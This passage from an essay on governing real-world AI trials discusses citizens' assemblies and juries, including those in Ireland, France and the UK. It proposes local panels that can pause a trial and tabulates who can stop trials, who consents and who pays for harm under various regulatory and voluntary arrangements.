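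Citizens' assemblies have sometimes influenced major decisions. Ireland's assembly met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 to discuss abortion, and 64 percent of its voting members favoured allowing it for any reason. Parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly wasn't the only cause, since campaigners had worked on the issue for decades, but it showed nervous politicians that ordinary people would accept a larger change than many had expected.

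In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on proposals from a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work. Joan Font and colleagues found a similar pattern in Spain. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), they followed 571 proposals from local participation schemes and found that officials were less likely to carry out those that cost a lot or challenged existing policy. A recommendation to halt a profitable AI trial would probably cost a lot and challenge existing policy, so officials might be less likely to follow it.

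In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped organise two citizens' juries on AI, with 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. The jurors cared more about accuracy than explanations when AI diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys with patients, but wanted explanations when it was used in recruitment or criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views in guidance for companies that it published with the Alan Turing Institute the following year, but the jurors had no power over any particular trial.

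Holding a five-weekend assembly before every trial would halt experimentation. An assembly would be more useful for questions that apply to many trials, such as how much risk strangers should bear or how quickly a company must tell people that its agents have entered their systems. Officials could then apply the answers without a new debate each time. A local trial, such as one of an AI tutor in a city's schools, could have a small panel of parents and pupils that meets during the trial and has the power to pause it. This would satisfy van de Poel's condition that people exposed to an experiment can influence it, and would make the panel a forum in Bovens's sense, one whose judgement has consequences.

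An assembly chosen by lot still leaves out foreigners, as an electorate does, and organisers can tilt its result through their choice of experts. Its members are a tiny sample, so most of the people exposed to a trial will never have heard of the assembly that spoke for them. They can still vote out politicians who followed its advice, which is a reason for an assembly to advise elected officials rather than replace them.

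### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement, with its status in December 2026 | Who can stop the trial? | Did those exposed agree? | Who pays for harm? | Are results published? | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Poel's conditions (academic proposal) | Whoever is responsible; those exposed have influence | A democratic body approves, and people can withdraw | Compensation for irreversible harm, by an unspecified payer | Not required | Possibly long |
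| EU sandboxes (national ones due by August 2027) | Developer or authority | Required for tests on real people | Developer | Yearly reports; individual reports only if the developer agrees | Up to 3 months to get in, partly recovered later |
| EU real-world tests under Articles 60 and 61 (high-risk AI only) | Developer or authority | Participants yes, with an exception for police; bystanders no | Developer | Test registered; outcomes go to the authority | 30 days where silence counts as approval |
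| Staged release (company practice) | Developer, unless people can download the model | Early users perhaps; outsiders no | Whoever existing law makes liable | If the developer chooses | Set by the developer; nine months for GPT-2 |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI) | Developer | No | Whoever existing law makes liable | Depends on the terms of access | Little |
| White House accord (voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December) | Developer and its board | No | Whoever existing law makes liable | Auditors report to the board | Little |
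| Illinois SB 315 (state law) | Developer | No | Whoever existing law makes liable | Safety plans | Probably little |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Nobody in advance | No | Developer, if the claimant wins | What emerges in court | None before the trial |
| Citizens' assembly (usually advisory) | Officials, if they follow its advice | A sample speaks for the rest | Not settled | Recommendations usually are | Months, but one set of rules can cover many trials |
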